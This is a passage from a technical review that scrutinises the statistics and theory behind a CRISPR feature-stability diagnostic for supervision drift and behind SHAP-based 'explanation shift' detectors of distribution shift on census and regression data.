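The paper's method section describes a different test, the rank correlation between coefficient magnitudes or impurity scores from two environments, but Shoeibi and colleagues do not report this correlation. They compare only importance rankings based on SHAP values, and they rate the agreement as "High" between cell lines and "Moderate" between dates.

These words would be uninformative even with numbers attached, because the two features are near-duplicates. If log expression and percentile rank are almost equal for most transcripts after rescaling, a model with weights of −0.6 and −0.4 makes almost the same predictions as one with −0.4 and −0.6. The importance ranking reverses and the rank correlation drops from 1 to −1, although nothing of practical interest has changed (own example).

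The opposite can also happen. If a model is retrained on data where both features have lost their link with the label, both weights shrink towards zero, but the larger one may well stay larger. The rank correlation would then be 1, even though the test should catch this case (own example).

Shoeibi and colleagues also do not name the model behind the SHAP values or make clear whether they froze it or refitted it in each environment. If they froze it, the change from "High" to "Moderate" reflects only a change in the inputs. In either case, XGBoost cannot contribute to the comparison, because it used only log expression and a single feature cannot be ranked.

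So the evidence for the diagnostic comes from the feature-label correlations. These measure how informative a feature is about the weak label, not how much a model depends on it. A feature can correlate strongly with the label but have no weight in the model if another feature carries the same information. The diagnostic is supposed to detect changes in what models rely on, and the study provides almost no evidence that it does.

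### Whether the shift score predicts failure

Shoeibi and colleagues also claim that larger shifts predict worse performance. They call the absolute change in feature-label correlation a shift score and correlate it with predictive performance across six pairs of environments. The correlation is −0.239 for ridge and −0.478 for the random forest. Both values have the expected sign but are far too weak to support the claim.

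Three environments form six train-test pairs if each direction counts separately. The score is the same in both directions, so it takes only three values: 0.186 between the cell lines on Day 2, 0.468 between the two dates, and 0.281 between K562 Day 2 and HEK293FT Day 7. The published correlations, −0.239 and −0.478, fit this reading exactly. A Spearman correlation between six performance values and three tied pairs of scores must be a whole number divided by √280, and these are −4/√280 and −8/√280 (own calculation).

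If the six pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as ridge's 71% of the time, and one at least as far as the forest's 40% of the time. Only a perfect ordering, with a correlation of −0.956, would have a probability below 5%. But the pairs are not independent, because all six reuse the same three environments. There are only three distinct scores, and chance alone would put them in the predicted order one time in six, so this design could not have produced a significant result (own calculations).

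Another problem is that the score for a pair of datasets is the same in both directions, while how well a model transfers can depend on which dataset it was trained on. More data of the same kind would not fix this. The next table applies the one-feature linear model to all six pairs, assuming that the model trained on Day 7 also learns a slightly negative slope. The figures in the last column were calculated for this report from the published correlations.

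| Trained on | Tested on | Shift score | Implied rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 Day 2 | HEK293FT Day 2 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| HEK293FT Day 2 | K562 Day 2 | 0.186 | 0.282 |
| K562 Day 2 | HEK293FT Day 7 | 0.281 | 0.001 |
| HEK293FT Day 7 | K562 Day 2 | 0.281 | 0.282 |
| HEK293FT Day 2 | HEK293FT Day 7 | 0.468 | 0.001 |
| HEK293FT Day 7 | HEK293FT Day 2 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The largest shift score goes with the worst ranking in one direction of transfer and the joint best in the other. Overall, the correlation between score and performance is −0.25, close to what Shoeibi and colleagues report for ridge. But the Day 7 slope is so near zero that it could have had either sign. If it had been slightly positive, the two models trained on Day 7 would have ranked the transcripts backwards, and the correlation would have been −0.79. With only six pairs, how well the shift score appears to predict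 performance can depend on the sign of a near-zero slope.

### The support from XPASC

In their survey of earlier work, Shoeibi and colleagues write that unstable reliance on features often goes with poor generalisation. They give no reference in that sentence, but an appendix cites one paper, *XPASC* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2022), for a similar statement, that a model can do well in its home environment while relying on unstable or spurious features.

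März and colleagues studied text classifiers trained on labels that come from simple rules. For example, one rule labels a YouTube comment as spam if it contains the word "subscribe". A classifier trained on such labels may learn little more than the rules. The researchers wanted to measure how far a model goes beyond the rules, and their score has two parts.

The first is a word's importance, E. They delete the word from a text and measure how much the model's predicted class probabilities change, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second is the word's association, A, which is the strength of its statistical link to the text's class minus the strength of its link to the rule that labelled the text, added up over all the rules that apply. With N texts and M words, the score is

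XPASC = 1 + (1/NM) Σᵢ Σ_f E(i, f) · A(i, f)

A high score means that the words the model depends on are more closely associated with the class than with the rules. For one news snippet about a married couple, a model with no mechanism to limit over-reliance on rules depended most on "father", which is linked to a rule for "not married", while a version with such a mechanism depended most on "wife".

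März and colleagues call this property generalisation, but they mean independence from the labelling rules, not good predictions in a new environment. They compute the score on the training data alone, without a second environment or a comparison of importances between two datasets, so the paper does not measure the kind of stability that a test for distribution shift needs.

Its findings on performance don't support the claim either. März and colleagues compared several training methods on four tasks: spam comments, question types, film reviews and marriages in news text. On the question task, the most accurate models had the lowest XPASC scores, while Snorkel had one of the two highest scores and the worst accuracy. Snorkel also had the highest score on the marriage and film tasks, where it did worse than März and colleagues' own models, which had lower scores. On the spam task, however,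 the method with the highest score, WeaSEL, was also among the most accurate.

März and colleagues also varied a setting that pushes a model away from the rules. On spam comments, the XPASC score kept rising as they increased the setting, but accuracy peaked and then fell. On the marriage task, performance dropped sharply at high settings. They conclude that the score and performance are not related one-to-one, and remark that more generalisation in their sense often seems to harm performance. The test data came from the same collections as the training data, so the results don't show how the models would do on data from elsewhere.

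The paper gives some support to half of the statement in the appendix. A model can score well on familiar data while relying heavily on words tied to the labelling rules, and those words could reasonably be called spurious. März and colleagues did not study whether this reliance is unstable or whether it leads to failure in a new environment (own assessment).

### Three samples and their limits

Besides the single task and the lack of validation on other datasets, Shoeibi and colleagues note that they tried few models and environments, with few measurements in each environment. They report point estimates without intervals or repeated runs, and call for resampling or further biological replicates. They also concede that the label may lose its meaning over time, which would be another explanation for the Day 7 failure. When they recomputed the labels from separate transcripts, ridge's scores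 between cell lines turned negative too, so the contrast between cell lines and dates depends on how they build the label.

The lack of replicates is the most serious of these for a stability test. The study's quality-control table lists one sequencing sample for each of the three environments used, plus two later samples that Shoeibi and colleagues dropped because almost none of the RNA fragments in them matched the human reference. With a quarter of a million transcripts, each correlation looks very precise, and its standard error would be about 0.002 if the transcripts were independent (own calculation). Resampling transcripts would therefore give narrow intervals, but these would describe only the three samples, not the cell lines or the dates.

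A second culture of HEK293FT cells, sequenced in the same way on Day 2, would provide the equivalent of a reliability ceiling. If the feature-label correlation differed by 0.2 between the two cultures, the difference of 0.186 between K562 and HEK293FT would not be evidence that the cell lines differ (own example).

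## Whether a change in supervision caused the CRISPR failure

Shoeibi and colleagues attribute the Day 7 failure to supervision drift after ruling out other causes. The labels are the same everywhere, so a new definition of the target can't be the cause. Ridge regression, the random forest and XGBoost all failed over time, so they don't blame the choice of model. Two simple remedies made no difference, so they also reject a superficial mismatch between the features on the two dates as the cause. That leaves, in their view, an unstable relationship between the features and the labels.

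The forest in this argument has trees of at most ten levels. Its rank correlation between cell lines is 0.364, rather than the 0.08 given in the previous section. That is close to ridge's, so the forest is no longer an exception. Over time, the forest has the best rank correlation of the three models (0.139) but the worst R² (−0.322).

They are right that P(y | x) differs between the dates. The clearest evidence is that the model using only a transcript's percentile rank also had a negative R² on Day 7. Percentile ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every sample, apart from ties, so this input has almost the same distribution on both dates and covariate shift can't account for much of the failure (own observation).

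The process that produced the labels ran once, so it can't have changed between the dates; only the features changed (own observation). Shoeibi and colleagues describe their design as "holding the supervision mechanism fixed", but later attribute the failure to "genuine instability in the supervision mechanism". Their data support supervision drift as they define it, which is an inequality between two distributions, but not their claim that the mechanism was unstable.

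### When the label contains the input

The label is a transcript's Day 7 response minus its Day 2 response, and the models' inputs come from the same measurements. This overlap alone can produce the published pattern. Unless a source is named, the algebra and numbers in this subsection are this report's own calculations. They assume that "response" means log expression, which is not explicit in the paper.

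Let a be a transcript's log expression in HEK293FT cells on Day 2, and b its log expression on Day 7. Suppose that b consists of a stable component t, and that a contains t plus an extra component e, unrelated to t:

a = t + e

b = t

y = b − a = −e

The label is then the extra Day 2 component with its sign reversed. Its correlation with Day 7 expression is zero, because t and e are unrelated. Its correlation with Day 2 expression is

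corr(a, y) = −Var(e) / √(Var(a) · Var(e)) = −√(Var(e) / Var(a))

If e makes up 21.9% of the variance of a, this comes to −0.468, the published value for Day 2. Now suppose that K562 cells share 60% of the extra component, so that their expression is t + 0.6e + u, where u is unrelated to the other components and gives the total the same variance as a. The correlation is then 0.6 × −0.468, or −0.28, and the published value is −0.282.

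This example does not include guide RNA efficacy, so the correlation can disappear on Day 7 without any change in efficacy or its link to expression. But the example uses three choices to fit three correlations, so the close match is not evidence that the example is true. A slightly better check is to fit a one-feature linear model to the example and compare its R² with ridge's, assuming the same average expression in every sample.

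| Setting | R² in the example | Ridge R² in the study |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.22 | 0.356 |
| Across cell lines | 0.18 | 0.331 |
| Over time | −0.17 | −0.145 |

The signs and the order are right, but the first two values are too low. Raising e's share of the variance to 35.6%, to match the in-domain score, gives 0.30 across cell lines and −0.23 over time.

The example gives one sufficient explanation but does not prove it. The paper reports Spearman correlations, while the algebra gives Pearson correlations. For normally distributed data the difference is small. A Spearman correlation of −0.468 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of −0.485, which would put e's share at 23.5%. But expression data are usually far from normal, because many transcripts have values at or near zero.

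The failure of all three models also fits the example. If t and e are independent, Day 7 expression contains no information about the label, and no model could do better there than predicting the average. Training a flexible model on some Day 7 transcripts and testing it on others would help check this. If it also failed, the problem would be a lack of signal in the Day 7 features, and no rule would work on them, whatever date it was learned on.

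Medical statisticians have long known about this problem, because they often relate a patient's first measurement to the later change. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that the first measurement and the change are always correlated, usually negatively. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials of blood-pressure drugs in which patients with high initial readings had larger falls. This led to the conclusion that the drugs were more potent in people with very high blood pressure, but the association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

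*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a general formula for the correlation between a first measurement and the change from it. If r is the correlation between a and b, and q is b's standard deviation divided by a's, then

corr(a, b − a) = (qr − 1) / √(1 + q² − 2qr)

The matching formula for the later measurement is

corr(b, b − a) = (q − r) / √(1 + q² − 2qr)

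Subtracting the first from the second gives

(1 + q)(1 − r) / √(1 + q² − 2qr)

This is positive whenever r is below 1, so the label must have a higher correlation with Day 7 expression than with Day 2 expression, whatever happened in the cells. The gap can be large even when the two samples are very similar. If r is 0.9 and the spreads are equal, the correlations are −0.22 with Day 2 and +0.22 with Day 7, a difference of 0.45. Shoeibi and colleagues report a difference of 0.468 as temporal instability. Two cultures of the same cells, sequenced on the same day, could produce a difference of that size if one of them were treated as "Day 7".

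This problem affects the comparison between cell lines less, because K562 expression is not in the label. The two kidney samples are both part of the label, with opposite signs. The published contrast between 0.186 and 0.468 is therefore between a pair with one sample in the label and a pair with two.

### Leakage and the recomputed labels

Shoeibi and colleagues consider whether their label leaks information. They argue that it does not, because the models never receive Day 7 features during training and leakage would have raised the temporal scores, which instead collapsed. This is a good answer to the usual concern that information about the test data has reached the training data. But here the overlap is between the input and the label. It raises scores when the input is Day 2 expression but not when it is Day 7 expression, so a collapse over time is to be expected (own observation).

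They also considered whether the percentile ranks might leak information about the label, since both are relative measures. Models that used only log expression behaved similarly, so they concluded that leakage from the ranks was unlikely to be the cause. But log expression comes from the same measurement as the percentile rank and overlaps with the label just as much (own observation).

A stronger reply is their second set of labels, which they call externally recomputed. For these, the transcripts used to construct the labels were separate from the transcripts used for evaluation. It is hard to see how this works, since a transcript's original label was the change in its own level, and no other transcript can supply that. The recomputed label is presumably a different quantity (own observation). The models did much worse on it:

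| Setting | Ridge R² | Ridge ρ | Forest R² | Forest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.081 | 0.131 |
| Across cell lines | −0.227 | −0.205 | −0.363 | −0.033 |
| Over time | 0.006 | 0.064 | −0.118 | −0.029 |

The main finding was that predictions transfer between cell lines and fail between dates, but with the new labels they fail in both cases. Shoeibi and colleagues nevertheless write that the qualitative pattern is unchanged, because in-domain performance stays positive, transfer between cell lines degrades and transfer over time collapses. Ridge does worse between cell lines, where it ranks the transcripts of the second cell line backwards, than over time, where it does about as well as predicting the average.

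Ridge's rank correlation is 0.205 in-domain and −0.205 between cell lines. A linear model with one feature would give this result if higher expression went with higher labels in one cell line and lower labels in the other. If ridge behaved like such a model, the feature-label correlation differed by more than 0.205 between the cell lines and by only about 0.14 between the dates (own calculation). The cell lines would then be the less stable pair, the opposite of the result with the original labels. The stability statistic would still identify the worse transfer, as it nearly has to when a model has so little input.

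Ridge's in-domain R² fell from 0.356 to 0.051, as it would if the overlap between input and label had produced most of the original signal. A noisier label would also lower R², so the fall doesn't establish that the overlap was responsible (own observation).

### A change of sequencing method

On the assumptions of the worked example, part of e must be something that both Day 2 samples share (own observation). If e were only random measurement error in the Day 2 kidney sample, it would not recur in a separate sample, and the K562 correlation would be zero instead of −0.282.

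The sequencing method is one candidate. The paper's reference list describes the three public records as follows, and its quality-control table gives the percentage of reads that the software matched to known transcripts.

| Sample | Record | Method | Reads | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT Day 2 | SRX30894811 | mRNA-seq | 494.8 million | 87.18% |
| K562 Day 2 | SRX30894813 | mRNA-seq | 434.7 million | 86.41% |
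| HEK293FT Day 7 | SRX30894812 | total RNA-seq | 73.4 million | 71.66% |

The sequencing method changes exactly when the date does, but it is the same for both cell lines. Any difference that Shoeibi and colleagues find between the dates could equally be a difference between mRNA-seq and total RNA-seq (own observation).

The two methods usually capture different molecules. Laboratories doing mRNA-seq typically select RNA with a poly(A) tail, a string of adenines at the end of most finished messenger RNAs. For total RNA-seq, they typically remove ribosomal RNA and keep most of the rest, including transcripts without a tail and some that the cell has not finished processing. A transcript without a tail would therefore tend to have a low value on Day 2 and a higher one on Day 7, even if the cells contained the same amount on both days.

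This effect would also change the measured expression of other transcripts, because transcripts per million is a share of a fixed total. If untailed transcripts make up a larger share on Day 7, the shares of the others must fall. Untailed transcripts would then get high labels and many abundant messenger RNAs would get low ones. This would produce a negative correlation between Day 2 expression and the label, including in K562 cells, because they went through the same method (own observation). The published figures are not enough to work out how much of the −0.468 this could explain.

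The Day 7 sample also has only about an eighth as many usable reads as HEK293FT on Day 2 (52.6 million against 431 million), which makes its values for rare transcripts noisier. But noise in b enters the label with a positive sign, so on its own it would make Day 7 expression correlate positively with the label. The published correlation is −0.001, so something else would have to cancel this effect (own observation).

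Shoeibi and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for technical differences between samples (batch correction), because they treat differences between environments as meaningful shifts. That is defensible for testing whether a model works on data from another laboratory method, but it is a problem for showing that a relationship changed over five days in the same cells.

### Two remedies that could not have worked

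Shoeibi and colleagues tried two remedies for the temporal failure. One was to add an indicator for each environment, set to 1 for transcripts measured there and 0 for the rest, so that the model could learn a different rule for each environment.

But each model trains in a single environment, where an indicator has the same value for every transcript. A constant column can't account for differences between labels, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, and a decision tree can't split on it. The indicators have different values on Day 7, but this doesn't affect the model's predictions. All six published scores are therefore the same to three decimals with and without the indicators (own observation).

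Training in several environments at once would make the test meaningful only with further changes. In a linear model, an environment indicator adds the same amount to every prediction in that environment, so it doesn't change their order. To learn different slopes for expression on Day 2 and Day 7, the model would also need the product of the indicator and expression as a feature, and labelled Day 7 data (own observation).

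The other remedy was to standardise the features with the mean and standard deviation of the training environment. This applies the same change of units to both datasets, so any difference between them remains. An ordinary linear regression would give identical predictions before and after. Ridge predictions can change because the penalty depends on the units, but with about 200,000 training transcripts and a penalty setting of 1, the change should be tiny. Shoeibi and colleagues report nearly identical results and conclude that simple distribution alignment does not help. Aligning the distributions would have required standardising the Day 7 features with their own mean and standard deviation, which needs no labels (own observation). That probably wouldn't have fixed the ranking either, given a feature-label correlation of −0.001.

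### The theorem on stability and transfer

Another problem with Shoeibi and colleagues' theorem linking stable importance rankings to successful transfer is that its assumptions exclude the kind of shift they are studying.

The theorem concerns an unobserved true efficacy, y\*. The weak label is an increasing function of y\* plus bounded noise. There is also a set of features, x_S, for which

P(y\* | x_S, c) = P(y\* | x_S) for every environment c

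They call this an invariant mechanism. In their set-up, the function that turns y\* into a label doesn't depend on the environment. If the noise doesn't either, then P(y | x_S, c) is also the same in every environment, and supervision drift can't occur for the features the proof relies on (own observation).

The proof assumes that the best predictor uses only x_S. This doesn't follow, because a feature outside the set can still add useful information within one environment (own observation). It then borrows a bound for covariate shift:

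R_c′(f) − R_c′(f\*) ≤ α Σ φⱼ Dⱼ

The left side is how much worse the source model f does in the target environment than the best predictor f\*. On the right, φⱼ is the source model's importance for feature j, Dⱼ is the difference between that feature's distributions in the two environments, and α is a constant that depends on how the researcher scores errors.

The right-hand side of the bound doesn't involve labels. If P(x) stays the same and P(y | x) changes, every Dⱼ is zero, and the bound implies that the source model is as good as the best predictor. The percentile-rank model comes close to this case, yet on Day 7 it did worse than predicting the average (own observation).

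The last step of the proof has another gap. Shoeibi and colleagues state that the sum on the right shrinks as the rank correlation between the two sets of importances rises, but the sum contains only the source importances. If two features have source importances of 0.7 and 0.3, and the two distributions differ by 0.1 and 0.5 on those features, the sum is 0.22 whether a model trained in the target ranks the features in the same order or in reverse (own example). The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a stability statistic to detect supervision drift.

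### Data that would decide

Shoeibi and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish supervision drift from a label that loses its meaning over time. Such a loss would matter to anyone predicting efficacy, but it can't explain the low scores, because they measure only how well predictions match the label (own observation).

One check that needs no new experiment is to split the Day 2 kidney reads randomly into two halves, then compute the features from one half and the label from the other (own suggestion). If the correlation stays near −0.468, random error in counting reads did not produce it. The halves would still share any error from growing the cells or preparing the RNA, and removing that would take a second culture.

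In *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues suggest another check for models that predict a change from some variable while also including the starting value. The researcher repeats the analysis for the change from the later measurement to the earlier one. If the effect is real, the variable's coefficient should change sign. If it doesn't, the cause may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the second time. In the CRISPR data, the variable could be K562 expression, with Day 2 kidney expression as the starting value in the first analysis and Day 7 in the second. In the worked example above, its coefficient would be positive both times (own calculation).

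The laboratory could test the effect of the sequencing method by sequencing RNA from both dates with both methods. If the Day 2 correlation largely disappears when both halves of the label come from total RNA-seq, the method was the main cause. If the correlation remains, the cells may have changed (own suggestion).

Five more days in culture could alone cause such a change. Cas13d can also cut RNA that no guide targets, which biologists call collateral activity. *Precise RNA targeting with CRISPR-Cas13d* (2024) reports that this happens only when cells produce a lot of the RfxCas13d enzyme. Including control cells without the active enzyme and measuring how much enzyme the other cells contain would help separate these effects (own suggestion).

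None of these samples would measure efficacy. To measure it, researchers would have to compare cells whose guide targets a chosen transcript with cells whose guide matches no transcript, on each date and with the same sequencing method. They would have to take the expression features from separate cells, so that the same measurement error could not affect both the input and the label. If expression predicted the measured knockdown on Day 2 but not on Day 7, that would be good evidence for the change that Shoeibi and colleagues propose (own suggestion).

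## Changes in SHAP explanations on unlabelled tabular data

Carlos Mougan and colleagues propose a detector that needs no labels from the target data, unlike the CRISPR diagnostic, which needs weak labels from every environment. They freeze a trained model and check whether its SHAP values have changed. They describe the method in a 2022 workshop paper and a longer 2023 paper, both titled *Explanation Shift*, and Mougan develops it further in his 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

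### The Shapley formula and the detector

For a model f with p features, the SHAP value of feature j in one case x is

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] · [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out j. The quantity v(T) is the average prediction when only the features in T are known, minus the average prediction over all cases. The last bracket is therefore the change in the average prediction when feature j becomes known as well as those in T. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in T come before j.

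With two features, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Suppose a model predicts x₁ · x₂, where the inputs are independent and each has a mean of zero. If only one input is known, the average prediction is still zero, so v({1}) and v({2}) are both zero, and each feature's SHAP value is half the product. For inputs of 2 and 3, the prediction is 6 and each feature has a SHAP value of 3 (own example).

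The detector relies on a property called efficiency, which is that the SHAP values of a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

If the distribution of predictions changes, the joint distribution of SHAP values must change too. The reverse does not hold, because changes in two SHAP values can cancel out.

To run the detector, a researcher takes these steps:

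1. Train the model on labelled source data and freeze it.
2. Compute SHAP values for source cases that the model did not train on.
3. Compute SHAP values for the unlabelled target cases.
4. Mark each source row 0 and each target row 1, and train a second model, usually a logistic regression, to predict the mark from the SHAP values.
5. Compute this second model's AUROC (AUC for short) on rows held back from its training.

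The second step uses held-out cases because an overfitted model may behave differently on its training cases than on new ones, and that difference could look like a shift. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector cannot distinguish target cases from source cases. If it can distinguish them, its weights indicate which features' contributions have changed.

Mougan and colleagues treat an AUC of about 0.5 as no shift but do not set a cut-off. Chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.02 with 500 test cases from each dataset, and by about 0.002 with 50,000 (own calculation). On large datasets, an AUC of 0.51 can therefore be strong evidence of a difference that is too small to matter.

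### The synthetic test

In their main synthetic test, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 source cases with two independent, normally distributed inputs. They fitted boosted decision trees to predict an outcome equal to the product of the inputs plus noise. They then drew 50,000 new cases in which each input kept the same distribution but the two had a correlation of 0.2. They compared the datasets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

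| Quantity compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.33 |
| Input 2 | 0.60 |
| SHAP value of input 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| SHAP value of input 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The tests on the inputs could not detect the shift, because each input's own distribution had not changed. A fairer comparison is with a test on the model's predictions. If the model has learned the product, each SHAP value is half the prediction, so this test would detect the shift just as well. The share of negative products falls from 50% to 43.6%, which gives a p-value far below 10⁻⁵⁰ with 50,000 cases (own calculation).

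Mougan and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, in which they added a third input to the outcome and varied the correlation between the first two. In the thesis, the explanation detector's output has a correlation of 0.99 with the size of that shift. The correlation is 0.97 for the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of predictions, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other, and 0.01 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the inputs.

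All these figures measure how well a method detects a shift, not how well it predicts errors. In the synthetic test, the outcome is still the product of the inputs, and most new cases fall where the model had plenty of training data. The model's error should hardly change, so the tiny p-values would be a false alarm if read as a warning of poor predictions (own observation).

Testing SHAP values rather than inputs can also prevent false alarms. In a 2022 paper, Mougan and colleagues increased an irrelevant third input by one standard deviation and reported no change in the model's performance. A test on that input detected the shift, but tests on the SHAP values and the predictions did not.

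This protection works best if the model does not use the feature at all. A linear regression will usually give an irrelevant feature a tiny weight rather than exactly zero. Rescaling does not affect the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so a test on that feature's SHAP value would detect the shift however small the weight (own observation).

### The SHAP variant changes the answer

Software can calculate v(T) in two ways, depending on how it fills in the features not in T. Interventional SHAP fills them in from reference data, ignoring the known features. Conditional SHAP takes the known features into account, so if blood pressure rises with age, an unknown blood pressure gets a higher expected value for an older patient. Mougan and colleagues use a conditional variant for linear models.

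Their claim that a change in correlation alters the SHAP values of a linear model depends on this choice. With interventional values, the formula given earlier for independent features, φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), also holds for correlated ones, so each SHAP value depends only on its own feature and the reference data. If the distribution of xⱼ and the reference data stay the same, so does the distribution of φⱼ, even if the correlation changes (own derivation).

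The joint distribution of the two SHAP values changes, but a logistic regression cannot detect the change. It separates the datasets using a weighted sum of the SHAP values, and each value has the same average in both datasets, so the expected AUC is 0.5. A detector that could also use the product of the SHAP values might find the change (own observation).

Conditional values behave differently. If both inputs have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, someone who knows only x₁ expects x₂ to be r · x₁. Putting this into the two-feature formula gives

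φ₁ = w₁x₁ + (r/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

With both weights equal to 1, a correlation of 0.2 changes φ₁ from x₁ to 1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ and raises its variance from 1 to about 1.18 (own calculation).

But this works only if the researcher estimates r from the target data. In the source data r is zero, so using that estimate reduces the formula to the interventional one and the change disappears. The derivations in both papers and the thesis use zero correlation for the source cases and r for the target cases. They therefore change the rule for computing explanations along with the data (own observation). Anyone who reports an explanation shift should state which SHAP variant and which reference data produced it.

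### Swapped ranges

Mougan and colleagues also give an example in which the explanations change but the predictions keep the same distribution. The outcome is y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise. In the source data, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the target data, the ranges are swapped.

The 2023 paper describes the predictions as uniform between 0 and 3, and the thesis describes them as uniform between 1 and 3. Both are wrong, because the sum of two independent uniform variables is not uniform. The predictions have a triangular distribution from 1 to 3, with its peak at 2 (own correction). The mistake does not affect the argument, since their distribution is the same before and after the swap.

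The linear model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ has SHAP values of x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5 when the source averages, 0.5 and 1.5, are the reference. The next table shows the ranges of these values, calculated for this report.

| SHAP value | Range in source | Range in target |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| φ₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The ranges do not overlap, so the detector can separate the datasets perfectly and its AUC is 1, the highest possible value. This is a false alarm, because the model's rule is still correct and its error has not changed.

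With decision trees instead, the same warning would be correct. The source data contain no x₁ above 1 or x₂ below 1, so the trees would treat every target case like the source cases closest to x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. They would predict about 2 for all of them, which is no better than predicting the average outcome. The detector's AUC would again be close to 1 (own example), so a researcher who saw only the AUC could not tell this useless model from the perfect one.

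### Census experiments

Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on 2014 census records from California and ran the detector on 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The others concerned employment, commuting time and whether the person had moved house in the past year.

As expected, California in 2018 was closest to California in 2014 on the income task. It is unclear which place differed most, because the 2023 paper lists Kansas for income and Puerto Rico for commuting time, while the thesis lists the reverse. The wording is nearly identical in both, so one of them probably has the task labels swapped (own observation).

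On the employment task, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where citizenship and military service contributed most to the difference. On the moving-house task, AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.70 in inland states and higher in Puerto Rico.

These AUCs measure how different the explanations are. The thesis describes the employment figures as the model's performance, but they are the detector's. Neither account compares the AUCs with the income model's error in each state. The census records include people's actual incomes, so Mougan and colleagues could have checked whether the model did worst where the AUC was highest (own observation).

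In another experiment, on an older census-income dataset, they trained a model without one ethnic group and then varied that group's share of the new data. The detector's output had a 0.98 correlation with that share. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the inputs had a correlation of 0.99, but according to the thesis, the difference is not statistically significant.

The result also depends on the model. When half of the new data came from people recorded as Asian, a group absent from the training data, one type of detector had an AUC of 0.522 for a decision tree and 0.619 for a logistic regression. A perfect detector would reach only 0.75, because the other half of the new data resembles the source data (own calculation). Some dependence is desirable, since the aim is to find changes that affect the model, but it means an AUC of 0.6 for one model is not comparable with 0.6 for another.

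### Does explanation shift track error?

In the 2022 paper, Mougan and colleagues conclude that changes in explanations can reveal and measure a fall in a model's performance better than changes in inputs or predictions. None of their experiments measures such a fall. They report performance only for the test with the irrelevant feature, where it stayed the same.

In one of its examples, P(y | x) changes as the outcome goes from x₁² · x₂ to x₁ · x₂². The SHAP values also change, but the new values come from a second model fitted to the new outcomes. Fitting that model requires labels from the target, so the example does not show that anyone could detect the change by monitoring the original model.

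In the 2023 paper, Mougan and colleagues withdraw the claim. They write that their method cannot predict a fall in performance, because P(y | x) may change and they cannot detect this without labels. They add that such predictions can be reasonably reliable only under specific assumptions, such as an unchanged P(y | x).

Mougan's thesis includes a direct test under roughly that assumption, using eight regression datasets. One of them covers the toxicity of chemicals to fish and has 908 cases and six features. For each feature, he sorted the cases by its value, trained a model on the middle third and tested it on all the cases. Selecting training cases by an input changes P(x) but not P(y | x), so this is covariate shift by construction (own observation).

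He then moved a window of 50 cases along the sorted data. In each window he computed the model's mean squared error and the value of each monitoring method. After putting both on a standard scale, he averaged the absolute difference between them over the two outer thirds. A lower average means the method follows the error more closely.

The thesis gives these scores for the fish data:

| Model | Bootstrap uncertainty | MAPIE | K-S on inputs | PSI | K-S on predictions |
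|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Poisson regression | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The thesis proposes bootstrap uncertainty for this task. The method refits the model on many random resamples of the training data and measures how much the predictions disagree. MAPIE is another uncertainty estimate, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test and the population stability index (PSI) measure change in the inputs. Bootstrap uncertainty scores best for three of the six models, but the K-S test does far better for the random forest and gradient boosting.

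There is no score for explanation shift on the fish data alone, but the thesis does report its average over all eight datasets:

| Model | Bootstrap uncertainty | K-S on inputs | Explanation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Poisson regression | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
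| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Explanation shift is worse than bootstrap uncertainty for every model. It is also worse than the test on inputs for every model except Poisson regression, where the two tie. As a rough guide, a method that always gave its average value would score about 0.80 if the errors were normally distributed, and one that varied at random would score about 1.13 (own calculation). Explanation shift scores 0.77 to 0.94, so it provides almost no information about the error.

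On a synthetic dataset with a linear model, explanation shift had an average score of 1.13, against 0.18 for bootstrap uncertainty. These results are the most relevant in Mougan's work to predicting failure, and they count against explanation shift even though P(y | x) did not change.

### Monitoring rankings in production

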